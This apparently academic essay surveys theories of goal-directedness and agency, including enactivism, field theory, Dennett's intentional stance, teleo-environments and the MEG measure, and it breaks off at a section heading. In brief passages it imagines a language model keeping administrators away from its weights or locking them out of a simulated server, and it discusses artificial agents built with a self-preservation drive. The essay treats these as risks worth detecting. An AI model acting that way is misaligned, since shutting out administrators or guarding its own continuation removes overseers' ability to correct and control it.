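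Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, extend this view to a person's whole identity, which they describe as a mesh of habits. In their account, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because doing so is part of the network of interests and plans that makes someone a philosopher. Aguilera (2015), in *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, looked for this sort of organization in simulated robots whose neural activity, changing neural connections and patterns of movement all influenced one another. He studied how such a robot could sustain its own organization through behavior.

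Habits explain the smoker fairly well, but they don't explain Pacific salmon, which swim upriver to spawn and then die. The salmon do this only once, so it isn't a habit, and Varela treats reproduction as something added to basic self-production, not as part of it. *What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023) defends a theory of this family and counts the relationship between agency and evolution among that theory's challenges.

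The reply about identity also risks fitting almost any action. Enactivists could say that a person who smokes is preserving a habit, and that the same person, if they quit, is preserving an identity as someone who cares about health. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which network a person is maintaining.

### Language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the 2009 conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They accept that these models can easily qualify as agents under theories of mind based on information processing, but argue that the models fail the enactivist test.

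A language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because people and machines outside it, rather than its own activity, build it and keep it running. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, the model also has no norms of its own, because developers choose the measure of error that training reduces and nothing threatens the model if it does badly.

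They give a more mixed verdict on the remaining condition. A bare model only responds to prompts, but developers now add software, often called a scaffold, that gives models memory, tools and a loop in which they act on their own output. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model with a scaffold to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. They think a scaffold makes the model more of a source of its interactions but gives it neither individuality nor norms, so a better scaffold alone would never produce a genuine agent.

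"Transforming Agency" calls a language model an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation. Its output is structured by purposes because it learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, but the model has none itself.

Their claim that a model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it is weak evidence that models lack norms, because they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models. The better argument is about where the standard comes from and how failure affects the system. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to begin outside an individual, as social norms do, if the individual internalizes them and success or failure has some effect on it. A model whose weights no longer change seems to fail this test. A model in the middle of reinforcement learning comes closer to passing, because what it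 does affects which of its tendencies grow stronger, a little as practice strengthens a habit. Enactivists can answer that the developers decide what to reward, but parents also decide much of what is rewarded in their children's behavior.

### Machines with nothing at stake

An obvious objection is that torpedoes and chess programs pursue goals regardless of what they're made of or whether they need anything. A ship's crew has to dodge a torpedo in the same way whether or not anything matters to the torpedo.

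Enactivists can accept that a torpedo has a goal in the sense of a tendency to reach an outcome, even though reaching it doesn't matter to the torpedo. Barandiaran and Almendros say that machines carry out operations toward end states while agents perform actions for purposes, and they use the word "goal" for both. They also say that people can give language models goals in ordinary language, and that the models can partly check whether they have reached them. So the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "goal".

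This makes the enactivist view easier to accept but less useful for predicting what machines will do. A language model that acted to keep administrators away from its weights would be worrying even if it had nothing at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves criticize people who dismiss language models as simple statistical processors and so overlook the risks their capabilities pose.

### Machines with needs of their own

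The 2009 definition doesn't restrict agency to living things, so an artificial system could in principle qualify. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose making artificial agents vulnerable and mortal. The environment could change an agent's sensors, policy and means of acting. For instance, a simulated agent might have to find some resource to keep its eyesight. The agent could also enter states from which it could never recover, whereas standard training often resets an agent when an episode ends.

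Such an agent would have a drive to maintain itself and to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how open its options are by empowerment, which is roughly how much control an agent has over the variety of its future states. A dead agent has zero empowerment, because every action leaves it in the same state. They argue that these agents might adapt better to new situations and come to care for others, since agents that cooperate can often keep more futures open than agents that compete. They acknowledge that the drive includes self-preservation and that agents can sometimes gain in the short term by restricting others. Having needs might make an agent a better candidate for having goals of its own, but it wouldn't obviously make the agent safer.

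Whether an artificial agent with needs would satisfy enactivists depends on where those needs come from. If a programmer writes a rule that the agent "dies" when a number reaches zero, the norm seems to come from outside the agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low is harder to dismiss. It can't move without charge and can't recharge without moving to the dock, so moving and recharging each depend on the other and would eventually stop without it. The robot also adjusts its behavior in a way that keeps both going. Taken literally, the 2009 definition seems to include the robot.

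Barandiaran and colleagues reply that regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a part that follows a fixed rule, such as returning at 15 percent charge. But this requirement would also exclude a bacterium that steered only by its sensors. A better reply is that the vacuum cleaner stays intact when its battery runs flat and will work again if someone charges it a year later, whereas sugar can't revive a bacterium that has starved to death. A machine that had to keep renewing its own parts to avoid falling apart would be much closer to the bacterium. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise doubt that grounding ends in a system's own organization is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

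## The view that the environment does the directing

Enactivists explain a bacterium's goal-directed movement by its need for food, while an opposing view emphasizes the sugar in the water, without which the bacterium would have nothing to guide its direction.

The best-known illustration of how much an environment can contribute to behavior comes from *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. An ant walking home across a beach climbs a small dune at an angle, detours around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon imagines showing an unlabeled sketch of its path to a friend, who might think a skier or a sailing boat had made it. He thinks the path is hard to describe because the surface of the beach is complex, not because the ant is. A machine with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around what it can't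 cross, might behave in much the same way. Simon thinks people are simple in this sense too, if what they have stored in memory counts as part of their environment.

Simon's argument explains the bends in the ant's path, but it doesn't show that the beach gives the ant its destination. Simon says that the path has "an underlying sense of direction" and that the ant has a general sense of where its home lies. He adds that another small creature might take a very similar path, but he specifies that its home is in the same place. An ant with a nest at the other end of the beach would cross the same dunes in the opposite direction. If someone raked the sand flat, the path would become simple but would still lead home.

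### Fields and what they guide

Babcock and McShea argue that direction comes from outside as well. According to their field theory, a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger field that guides it. They use "field" more broadly than physicists do, to mean any physical structure that contains smaller things and influences them over a wide area. Examples include the earth's magnetism, a chemical gradient and the banks of a lake, which steer rain down to the water.

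One of their main examples is the dung beetle. A beetle that has made a ball of dung needs to roll it away from the pile before other beetles steal it. It keeps to a straight line, because a curved path could lead back to the pile. It steers by light from the sky, such as polarized sunlight or the glow of the Milky Way. When researchers put shields on beetles' heads to block their view of the sky, the beetles became disoriented.

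The light accounts for both persistence and plasticity because it is present wherever the beetle might go. If a stone knocks the beetle off course, the beetle can use the sky to correct its heading. It can also set out from any side of the pile. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, make the same point with two watches. A mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, while a watch with a Bluetooth link to a phone corrects itself wherever its owner takes them.

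Field theory accepts that the beetle needs a brain, but it separates the mechanisms that carry out movements from guidance, which provides information about where to go. A homing torpedo's electronics contain no information about the ship's position until the sound of the ship reaches them. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea add an engineering argument that if a beetle relied on a built-in map or a fixed series of steps, one stumble or mistake in the map could send it the wrong way permanently.

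This is a good reason to expect outside guidance, but it doesn't show that such guidance is necessary. A missile with inertial guidance measures its own accelerations, calculates its position from them and corrects its course without any signal from a target. But its errors build up over a long flight, the kind of weakness Babcock and McShea would predict.

Some fields are hard to recognize. Caribou often migrate to escape mosquitoes, and Babcock and McShea treat the whole mosquito population as a field. A single mosquito is too small to contain a caribou, but they report that the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh roughly 96 million pounds at their summer peak and can take up to 300 milliliters of blood a day from one animal. The herd moves toward places with fewer mosquitoes.

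### Goal-directedness and self-direction

A field can also lie inside an organism. Babcock and McShea describe experiments in which researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece. The worm grew back with a head at each end, and did so again after further cuts, although its genes hadn't changed. Babcock and McShea conclude that an electrical field guides the regrowth. This field is inside the worm but outside the cells it guides, which is all that "external" means in field theory. A cell can follow a field in the surrounding tissue and also act as a field for its own parts.

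In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea distinguish goal-directedness from self-direction, which they call agency. They compare two swimmers who both move away from the shore. A rip current carries one out, however hard he swims against it. The other swims out to escape the noise of children playing. Babcock and McShea suggest that a large pattern of brain activity corresponding to her wanting quiet directs the smaller motor centers within it. Both swimmers' movements count as goal-directed, but only the second swimmer directs herself, because the brain activity and the motor centers it directs are both parts of her.

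Agency therefore depends on how many fields lie inside something and how deeply they are nested. A rock falling down a well is very slightly goal-directed and has almost no agency. A bacterium has some agency because it controls its flagella. A beetle has more because it has separate systems for steering by the sky, getting around obstacles and following smells, each with several levels. A hurricane also has a little agency, because its overall rotation directs the eye and the surrounding wall of cloud.

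A field outside the organism takes some control away from it. A bacterium therefore has less agency in a sugar gradient than when it wanders where there is no food, and a beetle gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes. Babcock and McShea accept these implications. They say that organisms do best when they surrender part of their agency to the environment, and that a bacterium that stays out of the gradient is fully an agent but starves. Their position is consistent, but their idea of agency is far from that of enactivists, who tie agency to an organism's own norms.

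Goal-directedness and agency are also less distinct than they first appear. McShea and Babcock measure how goal-directed something is by the number and depth of nested levels, with almost the same diagram they use elsewhere for agency. The main difference, then, is that a strong outside field reduces agency but not goal-directedness.

### Opposite directions in the same field

Two organisms can respond to the same field in opposite ways. Suppose that the concentration $c$ of a chemical varies with position $x$ along a line, and that an organism's velocity is

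$$v = k\,\frac{dc}{dx}.$$

The organism's velocity is $k\,dc/dx$, where the field provides the slope $dc/dx$ and the organism provides $k$. If the concentration rises by 2 units per millimeter, an organism with $k = 0.5$ moves up the gradient at 1 millimeter per second. One with $k = -0.5$ moves down it at the same speed, and a grain of sand, with $k = 0$, does not respond to it. Braitenberg's crossed and uncrossed vehicles differ in much the same way when they face the same lamp.

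*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem with a real animal, the worm *C. elegans*, which lives on rotting food among both nourishing and infectious bacteria. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, so the worms approach them at first, but after some experience with these bacteria they learn to avoid the smell. Since the bacteria haven't changed, the worm must have.

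Hill and colleagues rely heavily on the difference between the bacteria and their smell, which they call a marker. That part of the criticism seems weaker because a field theorist can say the smell was the guiding field all along, though the smell hasn't changed either.

Babcock and McShea concede that fields are "necessary but not sufficient" for goal-directedness, since most things under the Milky Way don't steer by it. This accounts for things like a grain of sand, which don't respond to the field, but it doesn't explain why two organisms that both respond to a field seek opposite ends.

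The dung beetle example raises the same difficulty. Babcock and McShea write that only the light carries information about where the dung pile is and how to walk away from it. But the sky looks the same from both sides of the pile, so two beetles could leave in opposite directions. The light helps each beetle keep its heading but doesn't determine what that heading is. Babcock and McShea also mention neurons whose activity correlates with "celestial snapshots". If a snapshot records how the sky looked when the beetle was facing the right way, the beetle's brain holds the heading.

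Field theorists can reply that the worm contains a second goal-directed system. The smell guides the worm as a whole, while some larger field in its nervous system guides the part that switches between approach and avoidance. Direction would still come from outside the part being directed. But something inside the worm would determine its goal, which is most of what internalists claim.

Proponents of this view could also point to the ecology in which an organism evolved. Babcock and McShea treat an ecology as a field that directs evolution, and their example is rails, birds that have evolved flightlessness more than once on the atoll of Aldabra. Perhaps an ecology likewise directed the evolution of worms that can learn. That would explain why worms can learn, but not why two worms with the same ancestry can respond differently to the same smell.

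### Whether every ball in a bowl has a goal

Field theory counts both the ball in the bowl and every falling rock as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock, in *Elusive but everywhere*, admit that nearly everyone else who works on the subject would find this outrageous. They reply that a rock is goal-directed only to a negligible degree. They also consider a single account for physics and biology an advantage, because a strict division would suggest that living things are not purely physical.

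The appeal to degrees shows that the theory doesn't equate rocks with people, but it doesn't show that rocks belong on the scale. García-Valdecasas (2025) gives a reason to leave them off in *Living systems are targeted*. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run toward greater entropy, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium. A ball settles at the bottom of a bowl as friction turns its energy of motion into heat. A living thing uses energy to avoid equilibrium, and it generates some of its own guidance.

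This distinction excludes the ball and is compatible with living things being physical. Its implications are less clear for hurricanes, which also use a flow of energy to keep themselves going.

### Looking for something that isn't there

Scheffler used the search for the Holy Grail as an objection to the cybernetic account of purpose. It is also a problem for field theory, because the Grail can't surround the people searching for it with a field. Field theorists answer that the field is the searcher's own desire. In McShea and Babcock's example, a man is walking to the post office to mail a letter. A neighbor stops him for a chat and a dog chases him off the sidewalk, but his desire to mail the letter keeps turning him back toward the post office. McShea and Babcock propose that this desire is a large, lasting field in the brain that physically contains the smaller systems for thought and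 movement.

McShea and Babcock call this speculative and say that it has no positive support, though nothing known about the brain contradicts it. It does give neuroscientists something to look for, because the thinking and motor systems would literally have to lie inside the wanting field.

Even if such a field were found, it wouldn't guide people the way sound guides a torpedo. The sound depends on where the ship is, so it carries information about which way to turn. A desire to reach the post office doesn't include directions to it. Someone walking there needs street signs or a memory of the route, and someone looking for the Grail has nothing comparable. The desire could explain why the search continues, but it wouldn't provide the information that Babcock and McShea said only a field could provide. An internalist could also accept nearly all of this account and call the desire a goal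 representation.

### Separating the behavior from its explanation

Hill and colleagues complain that many accounts, including Mayr's appeal to an internal program, define goal-directedness by whatever their authors think explains it. In some bird species a genetic program directs the song, while in others the young birds learn it. If goal-directed behavior had to come from a genetic program, the learned songs wouldn't count, and philosophers would have decided what causes goal-directed behavior before biologists investigated it. Hill and colleagues want to describe the behavior first and leave its causes open.

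Field theory mostly respects this order, since it uses fields to explain persistence and plasticity. The claim that a field guides every goal-directed thing could then turn out to be false. But Babcock and McShea count anything as a field if it has a consistent effect on something smaller inside it, and almost everything is inside something like that. They answer that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive, which may be true but doesn't make their claim any easier to test.

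Hill and colleagues allow for mistakes in their own description. Blood clots form when platelets, a type of blood cell, meet a short sequence of amino acids that a wound normally exposes. Platelets can also meet this sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery and form a clot where there is no wound, which can block the artery. Hill and colleagues say that the goal was still to prevent blood loss and that the clot was a mistake. There is no obvious way to identify such mistakes using field theory, because a worm that follows a smell to harmful bacteria may show as much persistence and plasticity as one that finds food.

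Even persistence depends on which goal someone has in mind. McShea and Babcock say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind deflects it. But the ball still reaches the ground, as the rock in the well does, so it passes the test if that is the goal, even though gravity is the same whichever goal someone chooses.

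## The view that goals depend on the observer's description

Whether a thrown ball shows persistence depends on whether an observer takes its goal to be the ground or its original path. Other accounts also need an observer, either to choose the good set for the thermostat and its room or to name a goal before calculating Lee and McShea's scores. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude more generally that a goal belongs to a way of describing a system, and not to the policy, the environment or the pair.

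### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes several ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as designed. People do this when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

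An observer using the intentional stance first works out what a thing ought to believe, given its place in the world. By default, it ought to believe the relevant truths that its experience has made available to it. She then works out what it ought to want, which for people includes food, comfort and survival. Finally, she predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. For example, she predicts that a chess computer won't take a knight if it can see that it would lose a rook by doing so. The stance also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. An electrician even applied the stance to lightning, telling Dennett that it wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

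Dennett had earlier written, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), that whether something counts as an intentional system, one whose behavior people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, depends on how someone tries to explain and predict it. Taken literally, this would mean that a thermostat has a goal for a householder who thinks of it in those terms, but not for an engineer who traces its circuit.

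The stance also risks counting everything as goal-directed. Dennett notes that someone could say the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and could then correctly predict that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because people learn nothing new from this prediction. They already knew what the lectern would do, and chose its belief and desire to match. That seems right, but it leaves open whether anything in the behavior of agents distinguishes them from lecterns.

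### Teleo-environments

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) turn this into a mathematical question. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received, and wants to find every goal consistent with that policy.

Each candidate answer is a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also gives a signal, which the system can't observe, meaning "success" or "no success". A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of achieving success at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the theorist may describe the system as believing that it is in this environment and wanting this success.

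The beliefs may be completely false, since a teleo-environment doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings. McGregor and colleagues point out that the goal and environment combined in a teleo-environment are hard to separate. When the thermostat was wired to a cooler, the goal that fitted its policy depended on whether the theorist assumed it believed it was running a heater or a cooler. If the theorist changes the assumed environment, the goal has to change too. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by taking the environment as known and inferring only the reward.

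### Every deterministic policy is the best way to do something

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. Under a deterministic policy, the next action is never random. A uniquely optimal policy does better than every other policy, so anyone who knew the teleo-environment could work out exactly what the system would do.

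The proof builds a suitable teleo-environment for any deterministic policy. Suppose a thermostat can receive two readings, cold and warm. Its "testing environment" sends these readings at random with equal probability, regardless of what the thermostat does. Each step brings a 3/4 chance of success as long as every earlier action was the one this thermostat would have taken. After a single wrong action, success is impossible from then on, which McGregor and colleagues call doom.

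The thermostat always does what it would do, so it keeps getting new chances. The probability that it has had no success after $n$ steps is $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks toward zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Now take a device that copies the thermostat perfectly, except that its third action is wrong if the first two readings are both cold. It fails if it gets those readings and the first three steps bring no success, which has probability

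$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{256}.$$

Its chance of success is therefore 255/256, slightly worse than the thermostat's. Any other deviation also lowers the chance of success, because every sequence of readings can occur and the device may always not have succeeded yet. The exact figure of 3/4 doesn't matter, but it can't be 1, because success would then come at the first step and nothing a device did afterward would affect the result.

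The other half of the theorem is that a policy involving chance is never uniquely optimal. Suppose a device tosses a coin to decide whether to heat the room. If heating succeeds 80 percent of the time and not heating succeeds 40 percent of the time, the device succeeds 60 percent of the time and would do better by always heating. If the two options are equally good, always heating does as well as tossing the coin.

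The thermostat is uniquely optimal for some goal, but so is a thermostat that follows the opposite rule, and so is a device that switches a heater on and off according to the digits of pi. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Being uniquely optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, because it only separates policies that don't involve chance from those that do. Policies that involve chance are also optimal, though not uniquely, in an environment where nothing can ever succeed.

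The theorem is a problem for methods that try to distinguish agents from non-agents by their behavior. McGregor and colleagues mention a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that does this by assuming a well-defined class of each. Such a method can work once someone has specified the two classes, but the theorem suggests that its results will depend largely on how they are specified.

McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it assumes success has not happened yet. For example, a castaway who has fired a flare may think there is a 90 percent chance that a ship saw it. If it did, rescue is coming whatever he does, so he should plan as though it didn't. Because of this result, we can't rule out contrived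 attributions by checking whether the beliefs they involve change in irrational ways. Even the testing environment becomes, after each step, a testing environment for the rest of the thermostat's behavior. Consistent beliefs are easy to attribute, as they were under the good regulator theorem, where even a doorstop could have one.

The results differ for systems with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues describe an absent-minded driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed any exits. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses the second. If he turns off at each exit with probability $p$, his chance of success is $(1-p)p$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Tossing a coin is therefore the single best strategy for drivers without memory, although a driver with memory could succeed every time.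 Whether his random behavior is the best way to do something thus depends on which other drivers the theorist compares him with.

The no-go result is also weaker than it may sound, because it depends on the theorist being free to invent any environment. Someone who knows the thermostat's output runs a heater, and assumes the thermostat is competent, can rule out the goal of making a cold room colder.

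### Reference frames

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that testing any of these conditions requires first making a choice, and they call the set of choices a *reference frame*.

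Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For the source of action, they compare a bird flapping its wings, which seems to be the source of its action, with a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball, which doesn't. Testing this difference formally requires a causal model, and the result can depend on which variables the modeler includes. Whether a thermostat is adaptive similarly depends on which kind of change counts, because its output changes when the room cools but its rule stays the same.

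Their example for goals is a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees. An observer can describe it as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and nothing it does will contradict this. Since a constant output is deterministic, there is a teleo-environment for which it is uniquely optimal. Similarly, an observer could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

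An engineer might turn the dial to 15 to see whether the thermostat is broken. If the output stays at 20, the engineer can reject the idea that the thermostat is trying to follow the dial, but not the idea that it is trying to output 20. To dismiss the second idea as silly, the engineer needs some principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Abel and colleagues count this principle as part of the frame.

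Abel and colleagues conclude that *any* measurement of agency depends on a frame, but their four claims are more modest. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that plausible causal models sometimes disagree, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. These claims could all be true even if some systems, perhaps including a crow that hides food for later, count as agents in every plausible frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame for later work.

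### What changes when the boundary moves

The claim about boundaries has firmer mathematical support. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that plays video games. Such programs often simplify the image on the screen before a neural network processes it. An analyst can treat this step as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The program runs the same way in either case, but Jiang shows that the choice changes several quantities in the theory, including the optimal policy.

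The following game is a version of one of Jiang's examples. A player's early moves set the share of red balls in an urn, from 50 to 100 percent, and the rest are green. The game then draws a ball and shows it on the screen, and the player wins by naming its color. Suppose the player is a program that turns every image gray before its network processes it, so the network can't tell red from green.

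If the analyst draws the boundary after this step, the agent receives only gray images, and the optimal policy is to fill the urn with red balls and say "red". If the analyst draws the boundary before it, the agent receives colored images, and the optimal policy is to look at the ball and name its color. This policy wins whatever is in the urn, so its early moves can be anything. They might leave the urn half red, and a program that copied those moves but received only gray images would win just half its games.

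Jiang also finds that a fixed policy's average score, from the game's usual starting positions, doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by letting the program play many games. So moving the boundary doesn't change how the program plays or scores, but it can change what the best play would have been. This matters because many tests for goals, including the one based on teleo-environments, depend on whether a system does the best it could for a given goal.

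### Measuring the fit of a model

Rajcic and Søgaard apply this sort of reasoning to measuring goal-directedness. To measure it, one has to write down a goal, and it is often unclear how specific the goal should be. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin or to win it within an hour. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, either to eat now or only to claim for later. Each added detail makes a different goal, and the same behavior can fit many of them.

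The tester also has to choose a model of the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of two mice racing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the best response depends on which is true. A full model would include what each mouse thinks the other is thinking, and would soon become too large to compute. Researchers therefore simplify, for instance by assuming that nobody else's decisions affect what the agent wants. The result then depends partly on the simplification.

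Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They suggest that researchers instead place AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents, vary the conditions and observe what happens. Researchers could then look for features such as persistence without assuming that the agents have intentions. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation may not resemble real life closely enough, and that it could soon be out of date because people keep changing how they use language models.

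Simulations would be useful for finding dangerous behavior. A developer who sees a model lock administrators out of a simulated server has reason to worry, whether or not the model "wanted" to do it. But a researcher who records persistence in a simulation still needs a frame to say what the agent is persisting toward. Simulations also cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate. To predict what the model will do on a different server, the researcher has to generalize, and "it tries to keep administrators out" is one way to do that.

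A goal attribution can describe how well a model fits and still be objective. Similarly, whether a shoe fits depends on the shoe and the foot, and describing the shoe differently doesn't change the fit.

### Dennett's defense of real patterns

Dennett defends the intentional stance roughly by saying that anyone is free to adopt it or not, but that "the facts about the success or failure of the stance" are "perfectly objective". He discourages reading the stance to mean that a thing could have beliefs from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's.

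The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a difficult case for Dennett, in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone. To them, people would be like simple thermostats. Dennett thinks the Martians would still be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every movement of his fingers, but may not notice that countless other movements, or another broker, could have placed the order with the same effect on the market. To recognize what these cases have in common, they would have to see them all as ways of ordering the shares.

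In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says more exactly what makes a pattern real. He prints pictures of alternating black and white bars, each made of 900 dots and obscured to varying degrees by random errors. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so listing the color of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and then listing the errors takes far fewer, since 10 bits are enough to pick out any one dot. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

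This is a reason to reject the testing environment as a serious account of the thermostat's goal. The environment has to contain the thermostat's entire policy to check each action, so its description is no shorter than a description of the policy. It is like the full list of dots, which works equally well for any picture because it uses none of the picture's patterns.

Dennett illustrates a useful attribution with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbors. Mathematicians have shown that a pattern of cells could work as a computer and so could play chess, though it might need about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she knew which patterns stood for which moves, she could look for a good chess move instead. She would sometimes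 be wrong, since the program might play badly, but she would do far less work.

By this standard, attributing a goal to a household thermostat is of little use, because the thermostat's rule is already about as short as any description of its goal. Attributing a goal to a chess program or a person is more useful. This result is consistent with the common view that thermostats are borderline cases.

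Realists can also accept that goals depend on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter per second relative to a train going 30 meters per second is moving at 31 meters per second relative to the ground. Both of the passenger's speeds are objective once someone has chosen the frame. But physicists can calculate one speed from the other, and nobody has a similar rule for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another. Until someone does, the comparison with velocity shows that something can depend on a frame and still be objective, but not that this is true of goals.

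### Choosing between attributions

The existence of real patterns doesn't guarantee that a system has exactly one goal. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of their patterns is real. He accepts that two ways of attributing beliefs and desires to a person may likewise be about equally good.

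But Dennett expects this to be rare for complicated systems. A simple thermostat's mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different devices. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, knew that Winnipeg is cold in December, and shopped for the cheapest fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes. Eventually, he says, only one interpretation of its internal states is practical, though others always remain possible in principle. This fits the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, which guarantees that a contrived alternative always exists but doesn't make that alternative any more believable.

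McGregor and colleagues say that their framework identifies which attributions are consistent with a policy but not which are better or more natural. They suspect that ranking the attributions may involve the limits on what real agents can compute. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose frames by how well they explain or predict. Millhouse (2021) proposes judging an interpretation by the length of the program needed to translate a physical system's states into the claimed pattern. If the system really has that pattern, a short program should be enough. This might count against interpreting a rock as a chess player, since the program would probably have to supply most of the moves.

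Choosing the shorter description won't settle every case. The thermostat wired to a cooler can be described as wanting moderate temperatures but being mistaken about its output, or as wanting extreme temperatures and being right about its output. These descriptions are about equally short and predict the same behavior. Dennett's rules for the intentional stance also conflict here. His rule to attribute true beliefs favors the second description, on which the thermostat knows it is running a cooler. But he also says to attribute the desires a system ought to have, and a thermostat ought to want a comfortable room.

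## Whether a goal can be measured from the policy alone

The rewired thermostat's policy fits two different goals. A tester who traces its output to the cooler is using information beyond the policy. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure goal-directedness, and all of them require the tester to supply something besides the policy.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system does. Its measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The tester states a candidate goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a numerical score. A policy has a high MEG if assuming that it pursues this goal lets the tester predict its actions much better than random guessing would.

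### How MEG works

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and heads for the cheese with probability 0.8.

The tester first writes down what affects what. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese. The candidate goal is to get the cheese, so the utility is 1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it doesn't.

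The tester then has to predict how a mouse with this goal would act. It would be too strict to expect a perfect mouse, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. For each possible level of success, MEG therefore takes the most random policy that succeeds that often. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is where the name comes from. The point is to assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies choose action $a$ with probability

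$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a']}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$ is the expected utility of the action. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the mouse favors better actions. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, at a large positive $\beta$ it nearly always takes the best action, and at a large negative $\beta$ it nearly always takes the worst.

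Next, the tester finds the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is $\ln 2$, because then $e^{\beta} = 2$ and $e^{-\beta} = 0.5$, so the predicted chance of heading for the cheese is $2/2.5 = 0.8$. To score the prediction, the tester averages the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the mouse did:

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Predicting the mouse's move by tossing a coin would score $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. Subtracting this from the goal-based prediction's score gives the MEG, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so the goal-based prediction scores 0 and the MEG is 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

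For a policy that makes many decisions, MEG adds up these differences, so a longer task allows a higher score. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that the policy is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves.

### The same mouse in other worlds

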